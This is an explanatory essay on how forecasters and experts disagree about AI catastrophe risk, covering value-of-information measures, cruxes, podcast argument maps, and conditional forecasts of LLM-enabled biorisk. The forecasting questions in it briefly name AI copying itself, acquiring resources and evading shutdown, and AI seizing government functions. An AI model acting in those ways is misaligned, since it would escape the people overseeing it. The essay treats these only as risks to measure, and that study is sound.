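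According to the Asterisk essay, starting beliefs like these come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. That fits the results of both studies, and would explain why one participant's forecast halved after a few months of news when most forecasts barely moved in eight weeks of debate. But the explanation is weak because it could fit almost any failure to agree, and the author concedes that it is circular to call an argument weak because it failed to persuade. The explanation would be more convincing if the same people moved together once strong evidence arrived. The sceptics did say that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real AI systems would move them more than theory had.

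### Trust in long arguments

The groups also disagreed about the value of theoretical arguments with several steps. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on them, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting.

Small disagreements about each step can compound into a much larger one about the conclusion. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each step a 76% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, ends up at 25%, while someone who gives each step 25% ends up at 0.1%. Those two totals are the medians from which the two groups started. A threefold difference on each step has become a difference of more than 250-fold, so a debate that slightly changed one person's mind about a single step would barely affect the final numbers.

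The concerned group replied that survival also requires several steps, since developers have to solve a hard technical problem, competitors have to show restraint, and governments have to react in time. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps makes survival look unlikely. Counting steps therefore can't settle the dispute, because the result depends on which outcome a person treats as the default.

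Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary argued about whether this is a general difference in outlook. One said the concerned group would be guilty of special pleading if it trusted long arguments only about AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, since the historical record favours the other side. The first reader thought this explained the long arguments but didn't make them more reliable, and added that an argument that doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough.

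That last point is fair but limited, because superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. In one large comparison, the average question was open for 214 days. Expecting little change works well over seven months, but much of the two groups' disagreement is about whether it also works over 77 years. Researchers could at least find out whether people who trust long arguments on AI also trust them on other subjects, and whether they forecast better or worse.

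### Loyalty, recruitment and funding

Some participants may have been reluctant to disagree with their own side. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the same question about well-known AI alignment researchers said their forecasts wouldn't change at all if those researchers changed their minds.

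Rosenberg and colleagues think this behaviour, which looks like loyalty, more likely came from people treating their peers as a source of information. If someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, they have probably learned something. On this explanation, you would ignore the other side's experts because you already thought they reasoned badly, not because you would lose friends by agreeing with them. Nothing in the study separates the two motives.

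A reader of the institute's summary thought the concerned group was under more pressure not to change its forecasts, because people who work on AI safety are among the most important people in history if they are right. The reader thought a superforecaster who moved from 0.1% to 2% would lose very little. But the concerned group made the larger changes, all of them downwards.

Recruitment probably matters more than loyalty. The sceptics had already been through a four-month tournament designed to persuade them and had finished it with forecasts below 1%. Because Rosenberg and colleagues wanted people who strongly disagreed, they ended up with sceptics whom the usual arguments had already failed to move. We can infer little from their result about people who are undecided, or about the officials and lawyers who have never heard either case in full.

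Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI safety, paid for the study. Its staff recommended or approved concerned participants and suggested reading for the sceptics, including a series of essays by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group received no comparable instruction in the sceptics' arguments. Open Philanthropy is worried about AI and would presumably have liked the sceptics to change their minds, so its funding is unlikely to explain why the two groups did not converge. But its network largely determined who represented the concerned side, and other critics of AI might have made different arguments.

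### Would data or AI tools help?

Language models can now do some of the work of an adversarial collaboration. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used them in a dispute over how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate that share more when the minority on the screen is also a minority where they live. The models extracted each camp's claims, organised them and drafted possible experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. People did overestimate more in that case, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

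Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ordinary collaboration, so nobody can say how much the models contributed. The timing suggests that the data mattered most, because the camps converged when they saw the results. A language model could probably have improved the summaries for the 2023 AI risk debate, but they were already good.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked whether future collaborations would do better with fewer people, research assistants, more time and in-person meetings. These changes would help if misunderstanding were the main obstacle, but the 2023 results suggest that it isn't. It seems more promising to add the part of the psychologists' method that the debate lacked. Opponents could design a test of existing AI systems together, and each could write down beforehand how every possible result would change their forecast. Bowes and colleagues'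 experience suggests that opponents should also agree then on how large an effect would count. The 2023 participants made a start by working with the organisers to produce about 250 ideas for questions that might change their minds, concentrating on those that would be resolved by 2030.

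## How can the questions that drive a disagreement be found and measured?

People can find the questions that drive a disagreement by interviewing each other, setting out each side's argument step by step, or using software to compare what the two sides have said. They can then measure a question by how much its answer would change one person's belief or the gap between two people's beliefs. In the most detailed attempt to do this for AI risk, the most effective question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

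### Double crux and argument maps

Double crux is a conversational technique that the Center for Applied Rationality developed for its courses and Duncan Sabien described in a 2017 essay. Two people who disagree stop defending their conclusions, and each asks what would change their own mind. They look for a question that is a crux for both, meaning that one answer would change one person's mind and the opposite answer would change the other's.

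The lawyer and the engineer who disagree about licensing AI models could try this exercise. The lawyer might admit that a licence would make sense if a model could do serious harm before anyone noticed it was dangerous. The engineer might admit that a licence would be unnecessary if tests reliably gave early warning. Their shared crux is then whether tests will reveal a dangerous capability before somebody uses it, which neither of them mentioned when arguing about courts and pilots. They can look for evidence on that question, or repeat the exercise if they disagree about it too. The swap test only checks a belief that someone already suspects of causing the dispute.

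For the 2023 study of AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues moderated about 35 hour-long video calls between sceptics and concerned participants that included something close to double crux. The calls helped to produce usable questions, so people with very different views can do the exercise. But there was no comparison with ordinary conversation, so it isn't known how much the technique added. Double crux also assumes that a shared question exists, and the study's results suggest that there often isn't a strong one.

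An argument map sets out the steps from premises to a conclusion, so that people can see which step they dispute. A well-known example for AI risk is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's chain of questions about power-seeking AI, in which readers give each step a probability and multiply the results. One sceptic in the 2023 study, who had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, worked through Carlsmith's questions and got an answer about a hundred times lower. The sceptic admitted to "hedging up", partly because 2100 was too far away to predict, and cut the forecast to 0.1%. The map exposed an inconsistency, but the new forecast was still about fifty times the map's answer, and it was further from the concerned group's forecasts than before.

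That is one person's experience. A map can also only include reasons that somebody writes down. Researchers have long drawn similar maps of the causal beliefs of managers and officials. Koçak and colleagues note that critics fault these maps for leaving out the emotional commitments that also explain why people favour a course of action.

### Value of information

Neither technique shows how much a question matters. For this, Rosenberg and colleagues used the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects to change a belief on learning the answer to a question. The belief in their study was the probability of U, the "ultimate question" of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants estimated that probability, the chance that a candidate crux C would come true, and the probability of U if it did. The formula is:

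VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability is from an old one:

KL(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

The measure of a change in belief is zero when the belief stays the same and grows as the belief moves. The formula multiplies the size of each possible change by its probability. The study's figures use base-10 logarithms.

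Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. The participant's estimate of the risk would fall to 6.2% if the crux came true and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The KL divergence is 0.0536 for the fall and 0.0025 for the rise, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013.

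The most informative answer possible would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 25%, that answer would be worth about 0.244, so the crux is worth roughly 5% of the maximum. The best question in the study did at least this well for at least half of the concerned participants, and it was worth 9.5% or more of the maximum for at least half of the sceptics.

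The sceptics' higher percentage is misleading by itself, because someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.1%, so an oracle would be worth only about 0.0034 to them, roughly 1/70 of its value to the median concerned participant.

A question can also be about an alarming event and have no value of information. The study's published data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, includes a sceptic with the alias Eve, who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance that two things would both happen by 2030: AI would play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks, and a cyber breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. The question's value of information was zero because Eve would still put the risk of catastrophe at 3% if both happened.

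### Why people can't expect to be persuaded

In the 25% example, the average of the two possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the present belief: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If the average came to 30%, the participant would already have reason to believe 30%. People can coherently expect to change their minds, but not to end up with a higher or lower estimate on average.

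Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, seem to follow this rule. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) compared prices on the market Polymarket before and after 2,088 pieces of news. In each of ten price bands, the average price after the news was within one percentage point of the average price before it.

The rule also saved participants in the 2023 study some work, because Rosenberg and colleagues could use the three probabilities each person gave to calculate the risk that person should expect if the crux did not come true. It exposed mistakes too. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but sees a 20% chance of an event that would raise it to 10% is being inconsistent, because the last two numbers imply a risk of at least 2%. The researchers dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because the probabilities were incoherent.

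The rule strictly limits how much sceptics can expect their forecasts to move. Suppose someone whose forecast is 0.1% saw a 20% chance that it would rise to 1%. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 0.2%, twice the current forecast. The chance of its rising to 1% or more therefore can't exceed 10%. Anyone with such a low forecast has to say that no likely event would change their mind much, though this may sound stubborn.

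One sceptic discovered the rule during the study. This participant had put the risk at 0.000001%, then guessed there was about a 50% chance that they would change their forecast in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. They realised that "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and raised it tenfold. The new forecast was still tiny, but the question "what do you expect to believe in 2030?" had done more to change it than most of the arguments about AI did.

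### Value of discrimination

A question that matters a great deal to one person may do nothing to bring two people together. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a question would narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs, on average. Rosenberg and colleagues define it as the present gap minus the expected gap after the answer:

VOD = gap now − [P(C) × gap if C + P(not C) × gap if not C]

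The gap between two people can be measured by adding two KL divergences, one from each person's point of view. For beliefs *a* and *b*, the sum simplifies to (*a* − *b*) × log(odds of *a* ÷ odds of *b*). Since the two people usually also disagree about the chance of C, the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. A positive result means they would probably end up closer together, and a negative result means they would end up further apart.

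In the report's invented example, Alice gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving and doom a 60% chance, while Bob gives each a 1% chance. If AGI arrives, Bob raises his forecast of doom to 60%, and the gap between them disappears. If it doesn't, Bob lowers his to 0.4% while Alice stays at 60%, so the gap grows from 1.28 to about 1.53. With their compromise forecast of a 50% chance of AGI, the expected gap is about 0.77 and the value of discrimination is about 0.5.

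Whether AGI arrives would be an excellent question for Alice and Bob, but it isn't a double crux, because Alice's probability stays at 60% either way. A pair who look only for questions that matter to both of them could miss it. A double crux can also drive two people further apart, if the answer would change both their minds but in opposite directions.

### Results from the 33 questions

Every two weeks, Rosenberg and colleagues turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions, 33 in all. Participants spent about ten minutes on each. They later spent about an hour on each of four questions, including a revised version of the one that proved to be the best shared crux. The table shows some of the questions. The middle columns give each group's median value of information as a share of the maximum, and the last column gives the expected change in the gap for the median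 pair of opponents.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.4% | 0.9% | 5.4% narrower |
| Will three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own forecasts of catastrophe? | 2.4% | 0% | 10.3% wider |
| Will two major powers be at war for at least a year? | 2.0% | 0% | 2.1% narrower |
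| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% narrower |
| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.5% | No change |
| Will US growth average at least 4% a year from 2023? | 0% | 0% | 0.1% narrower |
| Will the US require tests of AI systems before release? | 0% | 0% | Almost no change |

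The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do all three things in the real world. It was the strongest convergent question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up, about AI writing new AI software, was the strongest for seven.

The median pair on this question had the aliases Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned.

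| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they will | 15% | 31.5% | |

With a compromise probability of 22%, the KL measure of the gap shrinks by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7 points and get an expected gap of 21.5. (Weighting the two gaps in points directly gives 21.7.)

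The gap between Blake and Yael shrinks only if evaluators don't find the capabilities, because Yael then worries less. If evaluators do find them, Yael worries more, Blake hardly reacts, and the gap grows to 30 points. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, with a tenfold rise in their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave evaluators only a 1% chance of finding the capabilities.

Even the 5% depends on whose probabilities we use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now, because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average and Blake barely moves. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The 5% is therefore a compromise between Yael, who should expect no convergence, and Blake, who should expect a fair amount.

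Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each group should expect the other to learn. If the concerned participants are right about the chance that evaluators will find these capabilities, the question is about 120 times as informative to the median sceptic as the sceptics' own probabilities imply. A disagreement like this suits a bet because each side expects the other to be surprised.

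### Weak questions that sounded important

Near-term economic growth had no value of information for the median person in either group. More than half of each group saw 4% growth as irrelevant to AI risk, and many pointed out that the US had grown that fast before. Milestones in coding, robotics and mathematics had less than half a percent of the maximum value of information for the concerned group and none for the median sceptic. Another impressive benchmark result will therefore probably not settle the argument about extinction.

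For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which scored 8.9% of the maximum. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. Learning the answer would widen the gap for the median pair by about 5%.

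The question about mandatory testing shows that people can disagree strongly about something that isn't a crux. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US would require tests by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10%, but neither would have changed their forecast of catastrophe on learning the answer. They may still have thought tests were useful. Most participants seem to have considered everything a new rule would reveal about the world, including that a government might require tests because AI had become frightening. That bad news could cancel out the good news about the tests.

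Some questions probably failed because of their wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AIs with different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. But the median person in both groups gave no value to a question about whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this. One participant said such results were "not very difficult to demonstrate", and another had already reviewed a paper that claimed one.

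The two sides' best questions hardly overlapped. Apart from whether their own peers would change their minds, the concerned participants most wanted to know about progress on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) and war between major powers. The sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies were advancing and whether an AI had swung an election or sought power. Research that answered one side's questions would do little to change the other side's views.

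Ranking questions by expected value also gives a low rank to unlikely events that would greatly change people's minds. The median sceptic gave about a 0.2% chance that AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events, but would raise their forecast of catastrophe about thirteenfold, to 1.3%, if this happened. The median concerned participant gave a 5% chance that experts would agree on a theoretical solution to alignment, but would lower their forecast from 25% to 2% if they did. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and green flags. They are too unlikely to be worth waiting for, but they show that evidence could change either side's forecast.

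### Single questions and shaky answers

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each question separately, so their results can't show what participants would believe if several surprising things happened. The workload alone probably explains this choice. Larger combinations would have been impractical, and even the 528 pairs that can be made from the 33 questions would have taken each participant 88 hours at ten minutes a pair, more than the median sceptic spent on the whole project.

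This is a serious gap, because nobody can add up the effects of single questions. Two questions may provide much the same information. An AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown is probably also good at writing AI software, so learning both facts may add little to learning one. Other questions may matter much more together than separately. For example, someone might think a catastrophe has a 50% chance if AI gains a certain capability and safeguards also fail, and no chance otherwise. If each event has an independent 10% chance, the person's forecast is 0.5%. Learning that either one has happened raises it to 5%, and learning that both have happened raises it to 50%. The 5% for the best single question therefore doesn't limit how far several surprising answers could bring the two sides together.

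The forecasts behind the measures are also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing people in two separate events, their median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37%, above the 25% they had started with. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, so the killings had gone from a sign of higher risk to a sign of lower risk.

Participants may not know what would change their minds, either. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously. With only 11 people in each group, many of the rankings could also be due to chance. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the existing participants. Most of the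 sceptics' lower rankings turned out to be noise, but the concerned group's strong interest in 15% growth and in the views of alignment researchers held up well in this test.

### Mapping arguments from recordings

Asking people for hundreds of probabilities is slow, and most public figures would refuse. Koçak and colleagues avoid both problems by analyzing podcasts. The original version of their analysis classified each argument's premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The September 2026 revision separates forecasts from claims about the present, which makes it much more useful for finding disputes about the future.

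Two language models independently extract each speaker's conclusions and premises from the transcript, and a third combines their answers. The models check whether one person could hold both conclusions before looking for the root of a disagreement. The revised version covers episodes from 2018 to March 2026 and contains 1,943 conclusions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196.

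In the models' analysis, four of the disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy depended on their different forecasts of how gradually capability will arrive. A good map should show this kind of dependence, because the two men could then look for evidence about the forecasts instead of arguing about the other four disagreements.

The map also showed that many apparent opponents don't contradict each other. Optimists' and pessimists' conclusions were incompatible in 82% of pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% on jobs and 26% on AI companionship. For example, someone who says chatbots can relieve loneliness and someone who says human company is better can both be right.

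In arguments about existential risk, claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the root disagreements. Explaining how today's AI works is therefore unlikely to settle these arguments.

Koçak and colleagues also listed 70 causal mechanisms that guests used to argue about existential risk. Twelve speakers put forward the most common pessimistic one, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Ten optimists saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. According to the researchers, the underlying issue is whether AI is an artefact its makers can design and control, or a process whose results nobody can foresee.

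The method reaches people who would never join an eight-week study, but they can't correct its account of their views. In a real conversation, LeCun might concede a point or explain that he had meant something else. The map can show that two people disagree about a forecast, but it can't show whether a different forecast would change either person's probability from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 50%. To find out, researchers could take the most common root disagreements from the podcast and ask people for the probabilities needed to calculate the value measures.

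### Can language models find cruxes?

Language models can suggest plausible cruxes in seconds, but two studies from 2026 found that they are poor at identifying the ones that matter.

Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket. For each question, a model read recent news and proposed one crux that should resolve within a particular 30-day window. Another model then worked out when the crux had resolved, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved near that time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored an average of 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment chosen at random and 0.129 for the best moment chosen with hindsight. Only the top three models clearly beat random timing. Newer models may do better, since scores correlated closely with general capability.

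Wording also made a large difference here. After a jewel theft from the Louvre, one model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether police would arrest *and charge* one. The market moved sharply on the arrests, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. Charges came four days later, after traders had absorbed the news, so the second question scored 0.002 bits.

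In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can predict which questions its own forecasts will depend on. They had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times from the same set of scouting reports. They then compared every pair of forecasts for a game to find the factual questions on which the two disagreed. Separately, they asked the model to name these questions in advance. They did the same for 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts each.

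To compare the two lists, the researchers took up to 25 questions from each, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained questions from both. They then shuffled the labels to see how much overlap chance would produce. The real overlap was 13% for basketball, compared with 39% after shuffling, and 40% for Metaculus, compared with 71%. Overlap below chance means the model predicted a different kind of question from the ones its forecasts disagreed about. For example, one question it generated before a game was whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts disagreed about matters such as how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

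Identifying the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better, but a single basketball forecast still missed most of the questions that emerged from comparing all nine. The overlap was 19% for basketball, below the 25% expected by chance, and slightly above chance for Metaculus.

These results have limits. The models that predicted the cruxes were mostly small, and on Metaculus they had not seen the web pages the forecasts relied on. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, whether it would move a forecast by one point or by fifty. Most importantly, they studied a model's disagreements with itself, not disputes between people. The study still suggests that anyone mapping a human dispute would be sensible to have several people on each side write out their full reasoning, and to compare the texts instead of relying on the cruxes people name in advance.

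### Would a good map change a policy position?

None of these studies recorded people's views of a policy both before and after they saw a map, so none can show that a map changed anyone's view. Koçak and colleagues hope to inform observers and policymakers rather than change the speakers' minds. Reber and colleagues say that testing whether their cruxes improve people's forecasts would require a study with human participants.

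Answering the best crux of 2023 may also have little effect on people's policy positions. Suppose Blake and Yael both think a strict AI law is worth having if the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. Depending on whether evaluators find the dangerous capabilities, Yael would put the risk at 19.4% or 30.5%, and Blake at 0.196% or 0.22%. Yael would therefore support the law and Blake would oppose it either way. The evaluators' finding would change a person's position only if the threshold lay between that person's two estimates.

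The study's version of value of information measures changes in belief, but people who choose policies need to know whether an answer would change their decision. The invented licensing rule from the break-even example is worth adopting when the chance of a dangerous capability is above 10%. The engineer puts that chance at 60%, and a new test would move it to 40% or 70%. The lawyer puts it at 5%, and a different test has a 20% chance of raising it to 15% and will otherwise lower it to 2.5%. The study's formula values the engineer's test about twice as highly as the lawyer's. But the engineer will support the licence whatever the result, while the lawyer has a 20% chance of switching sides. If they can run only one test, they should run the lawyer's.

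## What can conditional forecasts tell a policymaker?

Policymakers can use conditional forecasts to learn what people expect to happen if AI gains some capability, even when those people disagree about whether it will. Such forecasts are a much less reliable guide to what a law would achieve. Governments tend to pass strict laws when they are worried, so forecasters may treat a strict law as a sign of danger, and a useful law can then look harmful.

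The lawyer and the engineer from the break-even example could both make conditional forecasts without conceding anything. Each would estimate the chance of a disaster in 2028 if an AI system passes a particular test by then, and the chance if none does. If both answer 1.5% and 0.25%, they agree about consequences. The lawyer, who gives the capability a 5% chance, expects an overall risk of 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.25%, or about 0.3%. The engineer, who gives it 60%, expects 1%. The whole gap comes from their capability forecasts and will close once they know whether a system has passed.

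If the lawyer had answered 0.3% instead of 1.5%, they would disagree more after a system passed the test than before. They could start arguing about consequences without waiting for the result. The economists who forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress answered the same kind of question.

### AI and biological risk

The best-known use of this method in AI policy concerns epidemics. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 59% of the experts had a background in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

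Every forecaster estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI could do, and under some combinations of AI capability and safeguards.

| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to produce a live virus | 1.25% |
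| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers. Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and make them harder to trick into giving dangerous help, and the law would require firms that make custom genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% is a fall from 1.25%, not from 1.5%, because it belongs to a scenario about what non-experts can do in a laboratory rather than one about a written test.

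A policymaker can use these figures in a break-even calculation. In the laboratory scenario, the safeguards cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, they would save at least 850 lives a year on average. Someone who gives the scenario a 10% chance would count 85 of those lives, and someone who is sure of it would count all 850. Each can compare their number with the cost of screening. A legislator would also want to know how much of the benefit comes from the screening law rather than the companies' measures, which the table doesn't show.

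### The condition came true years early

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, a few months after the survey, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. TIME naturally concluded in its headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

That conclusion assumes that people revise their forecasts as they said they would, and a later survey gives some reason to doubt this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made after the o3 result. The outcome they forecast was slightly broader than in the earlier survey, since it also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, their median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%,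 the same as the earlier baseline and a fifth of what the earlier experts had said they would forecast after such a result.

The two panels had different members, so the second may have been less worried to begin with. AI companies had also begun to add safeguards. But part of the reason is probably that the test result meant less than people had imagined. Someone who expects AI to pass a test after 2030 will, if asked to suppose that it passes by early 2026, picture extremely rapid progress elsewhere too. When o3 passed, that person could instead conclude that the test was easier for AI than they had thought. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the original experts again, which would show whether they revised their forecasts as they had predicted.

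Parry and colleagues also asked people to forecast the results of a randomised trial that tested AI's help in a laboratory instead of on paper. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or roughly five people in the internet group and four in the AI group. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it makes a large one unlikely.

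Virologists' median forecasts (30% and 40%) were furthest from the result, and superforecasters' (8% and 16%) were closest. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%.

Forecasters had also said in advance how other results would change their forecasts, which is more useful to a government than the small change that followed. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median forecast of an outbreak would be 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3%. An official who reads these figures before the next trial knows roughly how much each result would raise forecasters' estimates of the risk. The forecasters didn't expect results this high soon, since their median prediction for the AI group was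 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Their forecasts of an outbreak were also closer together in the second survey. But they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so they may have been responding to the evidence or they may have been conforming to the group.

### Conditional trees

A single conditional forecast leaves out the steps between a test result today and a disaster decades away. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to chain such questions together. In interviews of about an hour each, 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named an event that would greatly change this estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030. Assuming it had happened, they named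 a second event for a later date, and usually a third, revising the estimate each time.

Each link in a tree multiplies the risk by some factor. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a vaccinated person is half as likely to catch a disease as someone whose vaccination status is unknown. Learning that this person has also been exposed multiplies the estimated risk by 3.5, so the two facts together multiply the original estimate by 1.75.

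The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. One asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would take over a function of government in a way that seriously harmed people. Examples that would count were freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year and keeping 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers would change their own forecasts of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, scoring each by its value of information as a percentage of the maximum possible. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. The highest-scoring new question, about AI causing many deaths and the response failing, scored 6.3%. The highest-scoring platform question, about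 success in aligning very advanced AI, scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones.

The platforms were a weak benchmark because they choose questions to interest their users, not to help predict extinction. There were also only eight raters, and they made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The interviews, question-writing and forecasting took so much work that the researchers recommend the full process only for especially important subjects. But a government that wants early warnings of an AI disaster would clearly do better to commission its own questions than to use popular ones.

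The experts' mean forecast for the probability of extinction was 17%, and 13 of the 21 put it above 10%. As in the 2023 study of AI risk, the experts favoured questions about alignment and the superforecasters favoured questions about concrete harms, so a government's warning system should draw on both.

A policymaker can use a tree of conditional forecasts to decide what to watch, but not what to do, because McCaslin and colleagues did not require one event in a tree to cause the next. A question about restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13%, but the raters may have treated restrictions as a sign of danger, as participants in the 2023 study seem to have done with mandatory testing.

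### A helpful law that looks harmful

An invented example shows how badly conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is dangerous. The risk of a disaster is 10% if it is and 1% if it isn't. A law would halve the risk in either case, to 5% or 0.5%. Legislators notice some of the danger, so they have an 80% chance of passing the law if the world is dangerous and a 10% chance otherwise. Forecasters know all these numbers but don't know whether the world is dangerous.

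Out of 1,000 such worlds, 200 are dangerous, and 160 of these pass the law. Of the 800 others, 80 pass it. Two-thirds of the worlds with the law are therefore dangerous, and their average risk is

(160 × 5% + 80 × 0.5%) ÷ 240 = 3.5%.

Only 40 of the 760 worlds without the law are dangerous, so their average risk is

(40 × 10% + 720 × 1%) ÷ 760 = 1.5%.

The law would halve the average risk, from 2.8% if no world had it to 1.4% if every world did. Yet a forecaster who makes no mistakes will say that the risk is 3.5% if the law passes and 1.5% if it doesn't, and a minister who reads those two forecasts as the law's effect will vote against it.

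Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. That is a good reason to expect someone with high levels to live longer, but randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all. People with high levels are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Statisticians write P(A | B) for the probability of A when we observe B, and P(A | do(B)) for its probability when we make B happen. The minister wants to know P(A | do(B)), but the conditional forecast gives P(A | B).

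### Why markets and polls share the problem

A conditional prediction market takes bets on whether a disaster will happen and refunds them if the law doesn't pass. Traders can win or lose money only in worlds where the law passes, so they should price the bet at the risk in those worlds, which is 3.5%. More traders, or cleverer ones, would only bring the price closer to 3.5%. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, made this argument against futarchy, economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let conditional markets guide government decisions.

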